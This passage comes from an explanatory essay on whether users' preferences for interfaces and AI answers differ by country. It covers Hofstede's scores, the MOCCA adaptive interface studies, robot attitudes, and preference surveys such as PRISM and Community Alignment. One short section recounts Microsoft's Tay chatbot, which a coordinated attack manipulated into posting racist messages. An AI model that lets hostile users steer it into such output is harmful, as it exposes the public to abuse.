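Nationality also explains little of how individuals differ. McSweeney cites a recalculation of Hofstede's data in which nationality accounts for about 2 to 4 percent of the differences in people's values, and Hofstede's own figure is 4.2 percent. The figure in the meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues is much higher, at about 20 percent.

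Hofstede warned against applying the scores to individuals, though McSweeney argues that he often did so himself. Managers have done it too. In a case that McSweeney repeats from Breidenbach and Nyíri, the chairman of DaimlerChrysler rejected a Japanese manager for a plant in India, convinced that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together. The candidate was a Buddhist with an American MBA, and most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

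This objection rules out using Belgium's score to predict what one Belgian wants. It is a weaker objection to choosing a single default for Belgium, which only has to suit the average user. Marcus and Gould's rules have a different problem. A designer who knows how Belgians feel about ambiguity still doesn't know how many links they want on an airline's home page. Somebody has to check, for each rule, whether the cultural attitude predicts the design preference.

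Hofstede's scores correlate with other national statistics, such as income, so they have some meaning as descriptions of countries. Their ability to predict events is more doubtful. In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) examined a case study that Hofstede had used several times to demonstrate this ability, and found that the scores neither explained nor predicted what happened.

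### An interface that asks where its user has lived

The best evidence that adaptation can work comes from two computer scientists who built on Hofstede's scores and then tested the result on users. Reinecke and Bernstein, in *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*, describe MOCCA, an online to-do list that changes its colours, menus, help and layout for each user. It asks new users where they live, where else they have lived and for how long. It then calculates a personal score on each of Hofstede's dimensions:

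*personal score = sum over countries of (country's score × months lived there / age in months)*

A 24-year-old who spent 18 years in Belgium and 6 in the United Kingdom gets a personal uncertainty avoidance score of 0.75 × 94 + 0.25 × 35, or about 79. MOCCA compares each score with the world average and classifies it as low, medium or high. Users who score high on uncertainty avoidance always see a help wizard, while those who score low get short tips.

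The main test involved 41 people of 25 nationalities, all living in Switzerland, who had lived in about three other countries on average. Each person used two versions of MOCCA, one adapted to their own history and one that an American would get, without being told which was which. Both versions were in English, so the test left out translation, a large part of localization. The tasks were to create a category and a project, add a to-do item, and find the due date of an existing one.

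Participants took an average of 215 seconds with the adapted version and 276 with the American one, or 22 percent less time. They also made 69 percent fewer errors with the adapted version. Sixty-six percent preferred it, 29 percent preferred the American one, and the rest were neutral.

A website that chose its version by location would have given all 41 people the Swiss version, which differs little from the American one. Current location is a poor guide to the background of users like these, and a few questions about their past gave MOCCA much more information.

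It is less clear that culture explains the gain in speed. In the American version, users have to click on a category to see its projects and on a to-do item to see its details. Twelve people found the due date with a single click in their adapted version, but only one did so in the American version. Showing more on the screen probably speeds up this task for people from any culture.

The preferences raise the same doubt. If the American version suited some cultures better than others, Western participants should have liked it much more than the Asian and Latin American participants did. But 68 percent of the Westerners preferred their adapted version, compared with 74 percent of the others, a difference too small to mean anything in groups of 22 and 19. Reinecke and Bernstein point out that people rated the classical beauty of the two versions about equally, so they didn't prefer the adapted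 one simply because the American one was ugly. They concede, however, that participants might have been just as happy with a version adapted to someone else, which the study could have tested by giving people each other's versions.

Even among the 21 people who gave the most extreme rating for or against the adapted version of MOCCA, only 5 said they would refuse to use the version they liked less. All five complained about ugly colours.

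### Where the country scores failed

A second study avoids the problem with clicks because participants chose between designs on paper. In *Knowing What a User Likes*, Reinecke and Bernstein (2013) asked 105 people to assemble their own to-do list from parts, with three options for each part. They then compared these choices with the ones MOCCA would have made from each person's residence history. Random picks would match a third of the time.

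| Participants | Number | Choices that MOCCA's original rules matched | After learning from the country's most popular choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicultural | 30 | 61% | not applied |
| Thai | 30 | 61% | 66% |
| Swiss | 24 | 57% | 60% |
| Rwandan | 21 | 24% | 54% |

The rules worked much better than chance for three of the groups, which is evidence for adaptation, but worse than chance in Rwanda. Hofstede had never scored Rwanda, so Reinecke and Bernstein used his score for East Africa. The design research behind the rules had also mostly compared Europeans, Americans and Asians.

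MOCCA's rules for colour failed in Rwanda. They gave both Rwanda and Thailand, which have similar scores on most dimensions, a colourful interface, on the theory that people in less individualist countries like many colours. Of the 30 Thai participants, 26 chose the colourful version, but only 2 of the 21 Rwandans did. The Thai result alone would have looked like strong support for the theory.

Other parts of the interface needed no adjustment. One task concerned how firmly the program should keep users' attention on an open dialog box. The middle option was the most popular in all three countries, chosen by 83 percent of the Thais, 62 percent of the Rwandans and 63 percent of the Swiss. A single worldwide default would have suited most of them, but MOCCA's rules assigned the Rwandans a different option.

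Hofstede's theory may have contributed little even where the predictions were good. Reinecke and Bernstein's summary of earlier research links high power distance to fewer functions and less information on the first screen. Yet for a user from China, which scores high on power distance, MOCCA keeps buttons always visible, making the interface more complex. If designers can derive opposite rules from the same score, a rule's success depends more on testing than on the score.

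After learning, MOCCA followed the most popular choices in each country, but these matched only 54 to 66 percent of what individuals chose (final column of the table), even though the participants in each country were students at a single university.

More information about users' backgrounds didn't always help either. Reinecke and Bernstein expected parents' nationality to matter and tried giving it a weight of 25 percent. This changed the recommended design for seven of the multicultural participants and made the predictions worse for six of them. The numbers are small, but they show why even intuitive refinements need testing.

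### Do Japanese people love robots?

A common belief is that Japanese people love robots and Westerners fear them. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, quote headlines to this effect and list the usual evidence: Japan has robot pets, robot-run hotels and the friendly cartoon android Astro Boy, and it is the world's second-largest market for industrial robots.

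A factory owner buys a welding robot to get welding done, and guests may visit a robot hotel out of curiosity, so neither is a measure of affection for robots. Studies that report positive attitudes in a single Asian country also don't establish a difference between regions. For example, Yam and colleagues mention research in which Korean doctors and medical students welcomed AI in health care, but it had no Western comparison group.

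Direct comparisons of Eastern and Western attitudes to robots have produced conflicting results. Yam and colleagues cite one study that found warmer reactions in the East and another, by Christoph Bartneck, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues in 2007, that found the opposite. Bartneck's team surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the least negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype implies. About half the participants came from online communities for Sony's robot dog, Aibo, an unusual sample that makes the study better evidence against strong Japanese enthusiasm for robots than for strong American enthusiasm.

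People may also hide their feelings in a questionnaire or be unaware of them. In 2009 Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, using reaction times as well as direct questions. People who associate robots with pleasant things should sort robots and pleasant words faster when the two share a key. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant things, and robots more strongly than humans with weapons. Academics at two universities can't represent two nations, but if the Japanese were deeply fond of robots, the test should have shown some sign of it.

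Yam and colleagues accept that there may be no simple answer to whether Eastern cultures like machines more, but they propose explanations for greater acceptance in Asia. One is Shinto, in which spirits can inhabit objects as well as people. An appealing explanation for a difference can lead people to assume the difference exists without checking. A developer who gave Japanese users a more robotic or more companionable assistant on this basis would be relying on a difference whose direction researchers still dispute. Attitudes to robots in general are also a weak guide to what people want from a chatbot. Recent experiments with human-like chatbots test that more directly.

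### Siri's voices, and a chatbot that moved from China to America

When Apple introduced its voice assistant Siri in 2011, the default voice was female in the United States and male in the United Kingdom. Apple seems never to have publicly explained why. It may have surveyed British users, guessed what they would prefer, or simply had a good recording of a British man. Without knowing what Apple assumed about British users, if anything, we can't judge whether it was right.

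In 2021 Apple began asking English speakers to pick a Siri voice when they set up a device, instead of choosing one for them. It presented the change as part of its commitment to diversity and inclusion. Apple therefore no longer needed to know which voice the average British user prefers.

Microsoft's case looks more like an experiment. Its chatbot XiaoIce had attracted tens of millions of users in China, who talked with it for companionship and entertainment. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it.

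Two days after the launch, Microsoft's Peter Lee publicly apologized and explained what had happened. He said XiaoIce's success had made the company wonder whether a similar chatbot would captivate people in a very different culture. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users and built in filters, but a coordinated attack exploited a weakness the company had overlooked.

Microsoft had reasonably asked whether Americans would want what Chinese users enjoyed, but the Tay episode is a poor test of that because the failure was one of security. A small group set out to make Tay misbehave, and Microsoft withdrew it before ordinary users could show whether they would come back to it. Tay also ran on an open public network, where attackers could coordinate and everyone could see the results.

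### What poorer users were supposed to want

Many companies and aid agencies expected poor people in countries such as India to go online mainly for practical purposes, such as checking crop prices, finding work or getting health advice. The anthropologist Payal Arora spent years observing how people in such places used computers and phones. She found that much of the use was for leisure, including films, music, games, gossip and romance.

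Fieldwork of this kind shows that the planners left out a large part of what people wanted. They reasoned from need, as if people with little money had little time for fun. They would hardly have expected teenagers in California to use the internet mostly for job applications. The fieldwork can't establish what share of a country's internet use is leisure, and it doesn't imply that farmers have no interest in crop prices.

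Usage records might never have shown the error, because villagers who are offered only educational and farming services can't use anything else. Arora could see leisure use because she watched people use technology for their own purposes.

### Why some guesses did better

People who guessed wrong had inferred users' preferences from some other fact about a place. Marcus and Gould relied on attitudes to ambiguity, and the aid agencies relied on poverty. The robot stereotype was based on religion and factory statistics. These facts were often correct, but they were weak evidence of what people wanted. MOCCA initially relied on the same kind of inference, which failed in Rwanda. Its predictions there improved once Reinecke and Bernstein replaced the inferred preferences with the ones people had shown.

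The consequences of a wrong guess also varied, depending on whether users could correct it. MOCCA includes an editor that lets users change the design themselves, which Reinecke and Bernstein consider important because the rules may fail in other countries as they did in Rwanda. A user who dislikes the colours can fix them in a minute, but a villager whose internet centre offers only farming advice can't change what it offers.

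Famous failures are a poor basis for estimating how often localization goes wrong. Writers tend to retell them because a large company lost and a cultural explanation makes the loss memorable. Reinecke and Bernstein open their 2013 paper with one such story, Google's long struggle in South Korea against the local search engine Naver. They suggest that Koreans may have found Google's page too plain, but only as one possible reason. Naver might equally have had better Korean content or more loyal users.

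Successful adjustments and minor failures attract much less attention than conspicuous failures. Published experiments may instead be biased toward success, because the inventors of an adaptive system often test it themselves, as MOCCA's did. Nobody can therefore calculate from these cases what proportion of regional adjustments fail. To find its own failure rate, a company would have to test all its adjustments, including those nobody has complained about.

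## How much do preferences for AI answers differ between and within countries?

Researchers have recorded people's choices between AI answers in many countries, so they can check how closely those choices follow national borders. In the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

### Sixty everyday requests

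Values that divide people in general may not affect which chatbot answers they prefer, so the researchers began with an exploratory study of about 200 people per country. Participants judged prepared answers to ten requests and could describe a better answer if none suited them. They also wrote their own ideal answers to four more requests. The researchers considered four kinds of value difference, and the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions (traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values) distinguished people's preferences most clearly.

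For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matching the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny toast at an ex-boyfriend's wedding. Professional translators put the requests and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Half of the Indian participants preferred to read them in English.

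Every request came with four short answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3. One was the model's ordinary answer. To get the other three, the researchers told the model to reflect different perspectives on a value dimension, then picked one answer from each end of the dimension and one balanced answer. The answers differed along an Inglehart–Welzel dimension for 70 percent of the requests, and on gender roles or individualism for the rest.

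On the Inglehart–Welzel requests, people scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer, and 0 for the traditional or survival answer. Their position on each dimension was their average score. In all five countries, positions clustered around 0.5 but spread widely, and a substantial share of people held each of the four possible combinations of values. The national distributions were so similar that Zhang and colleagues concluded that the dimensions did not explain variation across countries for these requests. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel found that the same dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey.

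The paper plots the distributions but doesn't state their averages or standard deviations, so it gives no percentage to compare with the ones for personality or wellbeing. Some of the spread is also probably due to chance, because each score is based on few choices. If the requests were split equally between the two dimensions, each person saw about seven per dimension. The main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose the ordinary answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time, so a typical American has fewer than three choices left per dimension. Even if all Americans had identical tastes and were equally likely to pick each of the three remaining answers, scores based on three choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

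The plots could therefore look the same for a country full of committed traditionalists and secularists as for one where most people want a traditional answer about weddings and a secular one about the Normans. But this kind of chance variation averages out over 3,000 people, so it doesn't explain why the countries look alike.

### Who chose the ordinary answer

The clearest national difference in the survey is one that the main analysis leaves out. People chose Llama's ordinary answer at very different rates:

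| Country | Chose the ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random picking would give 25 percent. The gap between Americans and Indians is 26 percentage points, yet country accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in these single choices, because both ordinary and non-ordinary choices were common everywhere. Country would account for more of the variation in people's settled tastes, since a single choice depends partly on mood and wording.

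Values may explain the gap, because the ordinary answers mostly leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. The answers may also have lost some of their appeal in translation, since Llama wrote them in English. Or more participants in some countries may have clicked through the survey carelessly, which would pull the figure towards 25 percent. A regional adjustment might help if Indians disliked the values, but if the problem was the quality of the Hindi, the developer should improve that instead.

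Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these choices, because the ordinary answer often gave people a second secular-rational or self-expression option, which made the set unbalanced. When they included them, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a significant part of the population in every country still fell on the survival side.

### What the 41 percent figure measures

The researchers also gave the 60 requests to 21 language models and reported that the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of human preference scores. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from the same generation, which newer models have since replaced.

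Each model answered every request 20 times. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced answer that people had seen and judged which was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive. Averaging these judgments gave each model a position on the same two dimensions as the human participants. In English, nearly all the models were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

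To get the 41 percent, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This doesn't measure how many people like what the models write. If all 21 models had scored exactly 0.5 on both dimensions, the middle of the human distribution, only a quarter of people would score above them on both, assuming human scores are symmetrical and the two dimensions are unrelated. Counting people who score exactly 0.5 would raise the figure somewhat, but it could easily stay below half. And when Americans could choose an ordinary Llama answer, they picked it more often than the other three combined.

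The figure does show that the models have similar leanings. Many people chose answers with values that none of the 21 models tended to express in English unless asked to.

On answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 80 to 84 percent of the time about traditional and secular-rational values and 88 to 91 percent about survival and self-expression values, depending on the language. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A more serious limit is that the judge almost always had to assign an answer to one side or the other. A model whose answers were all very slightly more secular than the balanced one could score close to 1, the same as a model that was openly hostile to religion. People's scores, by contrast, came from choices between deliberately opposed answers. The direction of the models' lean is therefore more reliable than its apparent size.

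### How choices can hide a regional difference

Models' shared lean affects the answers users get today, and it can also affect what developers learn about users' preferences. Developers study those preferences by having people choose from a set of answers, which they usually produce by asking one or more models the same question several times. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15 percent of sets of four such answers included one expressing traditional values, and 30 percent included one expressing survival values.

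Suppose that 20 percent of users in country A, and 40 percent in country B, would pick a traditional answer whenever they saw one. A developer collects 1,000 choices in each country. Only 150 of the sets of answers shown in each country include a traditional one, so people pick it 30 times in A and 60 times in B. In the other 850 cases, people who wanted a traditional answer have to pick another, perhaps the shortest or friendliest, and the developer can't tell their choices from those of people who wanted a secular answer.

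In the developer's records, users in A chose a traditional answer 3 percent of the time and users in B 6 percent, a difference of 3 points when the real difference is 20. An analyst who suspected the problem could analyze just the 150 useful sets, but ordinary training uses all 1,000 choices, most of which carry no information about whether users prefer traditional answers.

Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words less predictable, doesn't reliably widen the range of values in its answers. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between the two; the wording changed, but the values stayed much the same. Using many models also helps little if they all favor similar values.

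### Asking for answers that disagree

The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They had the model write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," followed by a sentence on how to make the answers differ.

GPT-4o's answers to a user who wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the effect. Under ordinary sampling, all four answers began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Under the new instruction, one answer suggested using the chat to plan the neglected task, another warned that chatting might delay it further, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

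With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither value.

To test whether the wider choice improved training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). They prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary answers from Llama, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama. GPT-4o then simulated a user with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer, and the researchers trained a model on those choices. If the model has learned the preference, GPT-4o should choose its answers over the untrained version's more than 50 percent of the time,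 the win rate expected if it has learned nothing.

These are the win rates for Llama 3.3 after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers:

| Preference to learn | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
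| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

When trained on ordinary answers, the model barely learned the traditional preference, even though the simulated user always preferred traditional answers. The new sampling also helped with values that models' answers already tend to reflect, because a model can't learn to prefer secular answers from sets in which every answer is equally secular.

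Negatively correlated answers didn't help in every case. When the researchers simply showed a smaller Llama model ten examples of survival-oriented choices, its win rate was 43 percent with these answers and 49 percent with the original PRISM answers. Because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, the experiment shows that a preference can be learned, but not that people in any country hold it. It also doesn't show that the method reveals other preferences, since a set of answers with diverse values may not include a formal one or a funny one.

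Zhang and colleagues then used the method with real people to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and for 44 percent, people explained their choice in their own words. The dataset is a much better source for training than earlier ones, but it isn't representative of the five countries. Participants needed some English to follow the instructions. In the full Indian sample, 69 percent were men and more than 80 percent had a university-level education. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers built a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education and warn against treating it as fully representative.

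### When people choose their own topics

The researchers chose the requests in the five-country survey, whereas the 1,500 people in PRISM, born in 75 countries, mostly chose their own topics. Researchers steered some of the PRISM conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. All the participants spoke English. They rated up to four models' answers to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they rated highest. The written instructions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed come from the same project. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project on training models for individual users, uses PRISM because few datasets have the features this training needs.

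Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI from 0 to 100. For factuality, fluency and helpfulness, the averages were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of about 15. For value alignment, the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. People from many countries agreed that they want accurate and useful answers, but disagreed about how much an AI's values matter. A developer who adjusts a chatbot's values for a country is assuming that users there care about this, though many may not.

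In the PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues found that the popularity of the 21 models varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Regional shifts of several places could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the favourite model changed so often that the top ten were almost evenly matched. PRISM had only about 900 participants outside the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through 33 separate country studies.

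The topic of conversation also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If people in one region choose more controversial topics, they will seem to prefer a different model even if everyone's tastes are the same.

Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed about AI answers even when they had sent nearly identical messages. In one group of such messages, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists. Within the United States, the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others, so a developer could not have pleased most Americans with any single model.

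However, PRISM may understate how much people differ over values, both within and between countries, because its answers were at most about 50 words and came from ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users could teach a model little from such answers.

### Two countries, or two people?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to requests about gender, using the same material for both groups. Many of the requests were hostile or crude, and the researchers deliberately used a model without safety training so that participants would see some offensive answers. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

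People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85 percent of cases. This figure is high partly because about three people rated each answer, and a difference of one point on the five-point scale counted as disagreement. Three people choosing ratings at random would disagree 96 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure because it accounts for chance. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 among people of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity, so knowing a person's group was a poor guide to how they would judge an answer.

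Ali and colleagues included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity in their statistical analysis, but the significant effects they highlight all concern the last four. Men, for example, rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 28 percent more sensitive than liberals did. This suggests that developers trying to predict reactions to such answers would learn more from a user's gender or politics than from whether the user lives in Germany or the United States. The study offers little evidence about how Germany compares with a country like Nigeria, since both countries it covered are rich and Western.

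The study also compared a model trained on every individual rating with one trained on the majority verdict for each answer, which leaves out disagreement among raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more. Developers who collect ratings separately in each country, then train on each country's majority view, could lose useful information in the same way.

### Questions with a local answer

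On some questions, people from the same culture agree closely. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had native speakers rate how culturally appropriate various answers were. One question was whether it is bad to give someone a red envelope containing 40 yuan. Before training on these ratings, a model replied that money is money. Afterwards, it explained that the number four sounds like the word for death and is considered unlucky.

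When additional native speakers rated some of the same answers, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92, about twice as high as in the US–German study. The questions in the two studies were different, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that Arabs, Chinese and Japanese are more uniform than Americans and Germans. There is a fairly definite answer to whether four is unlucky, and people can know the custom without caring about it, while whether an answer about women is disrespectful depends much more on the person.

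The sample was also tiny, with two Arab annotators doing the original ratings and a third checking them. Three people are too few to show that Moroccans and Iraqis agree, and one question in CARE is about a specifically Lebanese proverb on hot bread.

Training on the ratings improved most of the models. On questions about Arab culture, Google's Gemma 2 rose from 5.3 to 5.8 out of 10, as graded by GPT-4o against human reference answers. On Chinese culture, a small Llama model rose from 3.8 to 4.9, while Mistral 7B hardly changed. Guo and colleagues report that their ratings worked better than general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples. A few well-informed people can thus teach a model a custom that most locals recognise, but developers need a large and varied sample to learn what the public wants on matters where people disagree.

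### Fourteen countries' morals for the same stories

Stories are a good test of whether people in different countries interpret the same material differently. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a moral for each story, for a total of 588.

When people wrote morals for the same story in different languages, the average similarity in meaning between two morals was 0.42, as measured by computer. Morals in the same language were only about 0.01 more similar, and this difference was statistically significant in only one of the paper's two versions of the analysis. Two readers in Hungary therefore disagreed about a story's lesson almost as much as a reader in Hungary and a reader in Brazil did. However, the study had only three people per story and language,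 so it could easily have missed subtle cultural patterns.

The morals that models drew from stories varied less across languages than the morals people drew. Wu and Piper told the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, but the similarity between GPT-4o's morals in different languages was still about 0.68. For one Dutch detective story, its morals mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

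Readers in the 14 countries then chose between pairs of morals. They strongly preferred morals written for the story over morals taken from another story. They also slightly preferred morals by people from their own country and language, which is evidence that culture has some influence. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human ones came from their own culture. Fluent writing may have mattered more to them than cultural closeness, much as many people in the five-country survey chose Llama's ordinary answer over answers with more distinctive values. A developer who saw only these choices might conclude that readers everywhere want the same few lessons, but the wide range of morals people wrote themselves suggests otherwise.

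### Why a small average gap can still matter

Taras, Steel and Kirkman's meta-analysis found that country explains around 20 percent of the variation in cultural values, so one might expect clearer national differences in what people want from AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their requests were too ordinary to reveal such differences. The World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions cover the importance of God, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and national pride. Few people need to draw on their views about these topics to choose a present for a five-year-old niece.

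An average over many topics can also hide a large gap on one of them. Suppose two countries differ by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 1 when users ask about bereavement, but don't differ on anything else. If one request in twenty is about bereavement, the average gap is 0.02. The countries would look almost identical in a survey, but a chatbot with the same default for both could regularly disappoint grieving users in one of them. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, for example if a country is more traditional than average about family and less so about religion.

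Small gaps between countries' averages also have larger effects at the extremes. Suppose the wish for religious language follows a bell curve in each of two countries, and the average in country B is 0.3 standard deviations higher than in country A. Country explains only about 2 percent of the variation, but 4.5 percent of people in B, compared with 2.3 percent in A, want religious language more than two standard deviations above A's average. A company with millions of users in B would receive many more requests and complaints from such people than it would from the same number of users in A. Making religious language the default in B would still be a mistake, because more than 95 percent of people there are below that level. The company would do better to respond to what individual users say about their faith.

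Existing preference data can't show how much preferences differ between countries on politics and other sensitive subjects. To compare countries fairly, researchers need many people to judge answers to the same request. The Community Alignment dataset has such judgments for more than 2,500 sets of answers, but Zhang and colleagues told the model that drafted the shared requests to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Participants could bring up religion or politics in their own requests, but those judgments don't allow the same comparison because each person was judging answers to a different question.

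## Do users in some regions want a more human-like AI?

Developers have to decide how human-like a chatbot should seem. A common assumption is that East Asian users want connection and companionship from AI, while Western users want a tool they control. A company that believed this might have its chatbot use a name, express feelings and make small talk in Tokyo but not in Chicago.

Yam and colleagues offer a theory that would support the company. They trace Western unease about machines to human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ in kind from everything else in nature, which makes a capable machine look like a rival. In the English abstract, they only hypothesize that Asians "might be more accepting" of machines. The Chinese abstract, however, presents greater Asian acceptance as a finding, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the article as having found it.

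### An imagined AI

The best survey evidence for the assumption comes from Ge and colleagues, who start from a distinction in cultural psychology. People with an independent model of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on them to pursue their own goals. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Ge and colleagues treat AI as part of those surroundings, so they expect the first group to want to control it and the second to want to connect with it.

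In a pilot study, 373 people chose among seven pictures showing how strongly a person and the environment should ideally influence each other. Chinese respondents gave the environment more influence than European Americans or African Americans did, though differences between the groups explained only about 7 percent of the variation in responses.

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six future systems, such as an AI that manages a home, a factory or someone's wellbeing. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to have a sense of connection with it. They also chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with feelings or one without.

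| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Chose an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

Cultural group explained about 5 percent of the variation in how important people considered control, 17 percent for connection and 33 percent for the nine choices combined, so it predicted the wish for control much less well than the other preferences.

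Differences in how people use rating scales can't easily explain these results. A tendency to agree would have raised the Chinese ratings of both control and connection, but the rating for control was lower. A preference for the middle of the scale would have pulled both ratings towards 3, but the Chinese rating for connection was well above 3. Such differences also couldn't have affected the nine choices, which didn't use a rating scale.

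The results still don't fit the simple version of the assumption. Chinese respondents wanted both control and connection, rating them almost equally (3.72 and 3.81), while European Americans cared much more about one than the other. The gap in connection ratings between European Americans and African Americans was also more than two fifths as large as the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents. A developer who based a single American default on the European American average would misjudge what many Americans want.

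The Chinese sample, which Ge and colleagues recruited in Beijing, was younger than the others and 70 percent male, but the differences in preferences remained after statistical adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A more serious limit is that participants didn't use an AI, and Ge and colleagues say they don't know whether the stated preferences predict how people would behave with a real product. None of the six systems was a companion, and wanting a sense of connection with a factory's AI is very different from wanting to confide in a chatbot.

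### A chatbot, a friend or a stranger

Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine asked about companionship more directly in two studies with 1,659 people, which Setionago (2025) summarised in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. In the first, 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian and 256 of European descent, estimated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, with a friend and with a stranger.

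On average, both groups preferred talking to a person, even a stranger, over a chatbot, but the preference was weaker among the East Asian students. The gap between friend and chatbot was 1.6 standard deviations for them and 2.85 for the European students. The gap between stranger and chatbot was 0.23 for the East Asian students and 0.99 for the European students.

The second study compared 360 American, 310 Japanese and 314 Chinese adults. Chinese participants expected to enjoy the chatbot more than a stranger but less than a friend. Americans expected to enjoy both the stranger and the friend more than the chatbot.

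Part of this pattern could come from how people use rating scales. East Asian participants generally rated the chatbot higher than Westerners did but rated friends and strangers lower, as would happen if they avoided the ends of the scale. But that habit couldn't lead people to rate a chatbot above a stranger, so the Chinese result is harder to explain this way.

Participants also read a text conversation, after which one of the speakers reported feeling very emotionally connected to the other. Folk and colleagues told some participants that the other speaker was a chatbot and others that it was a human. The Americans approved less of the bond with a chatbot, by 0.6 standard deviations. For the Chinese, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The Japanese also approved less of the bond with a chatbot, by an amount not significantly different from the Americans'. They found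 the conversation more unnerving than the Americans did, whether they were told the other speaker was a chatbot or a human.

Folk and colleagues attribute the differences partly to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups a third variable accounts for. In the student study, a general measure of anthropomorphism didn't account for the gap in expected enjoyment. One item from that measure, on whether the average robot has consciousness, accounted for only about a tenth of the gap, and the researchers picked it after seeing the data.

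In the second study, the researchers predicted the result in advance and used a new eight-item scale about technology. This time anthropomorphism accounted for part of the gap between Americans and both East Asian samples. But they measured everything in a single survey, so it's unclear whether people enjoy chatbots because the chatbots seem human or see them as human because they enjoy using them.

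In the student study, East Asian students born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere. A developer who infers what users want from their language or ancestry may therefore misjudge them.

### Ten countries talk to the same chatbot

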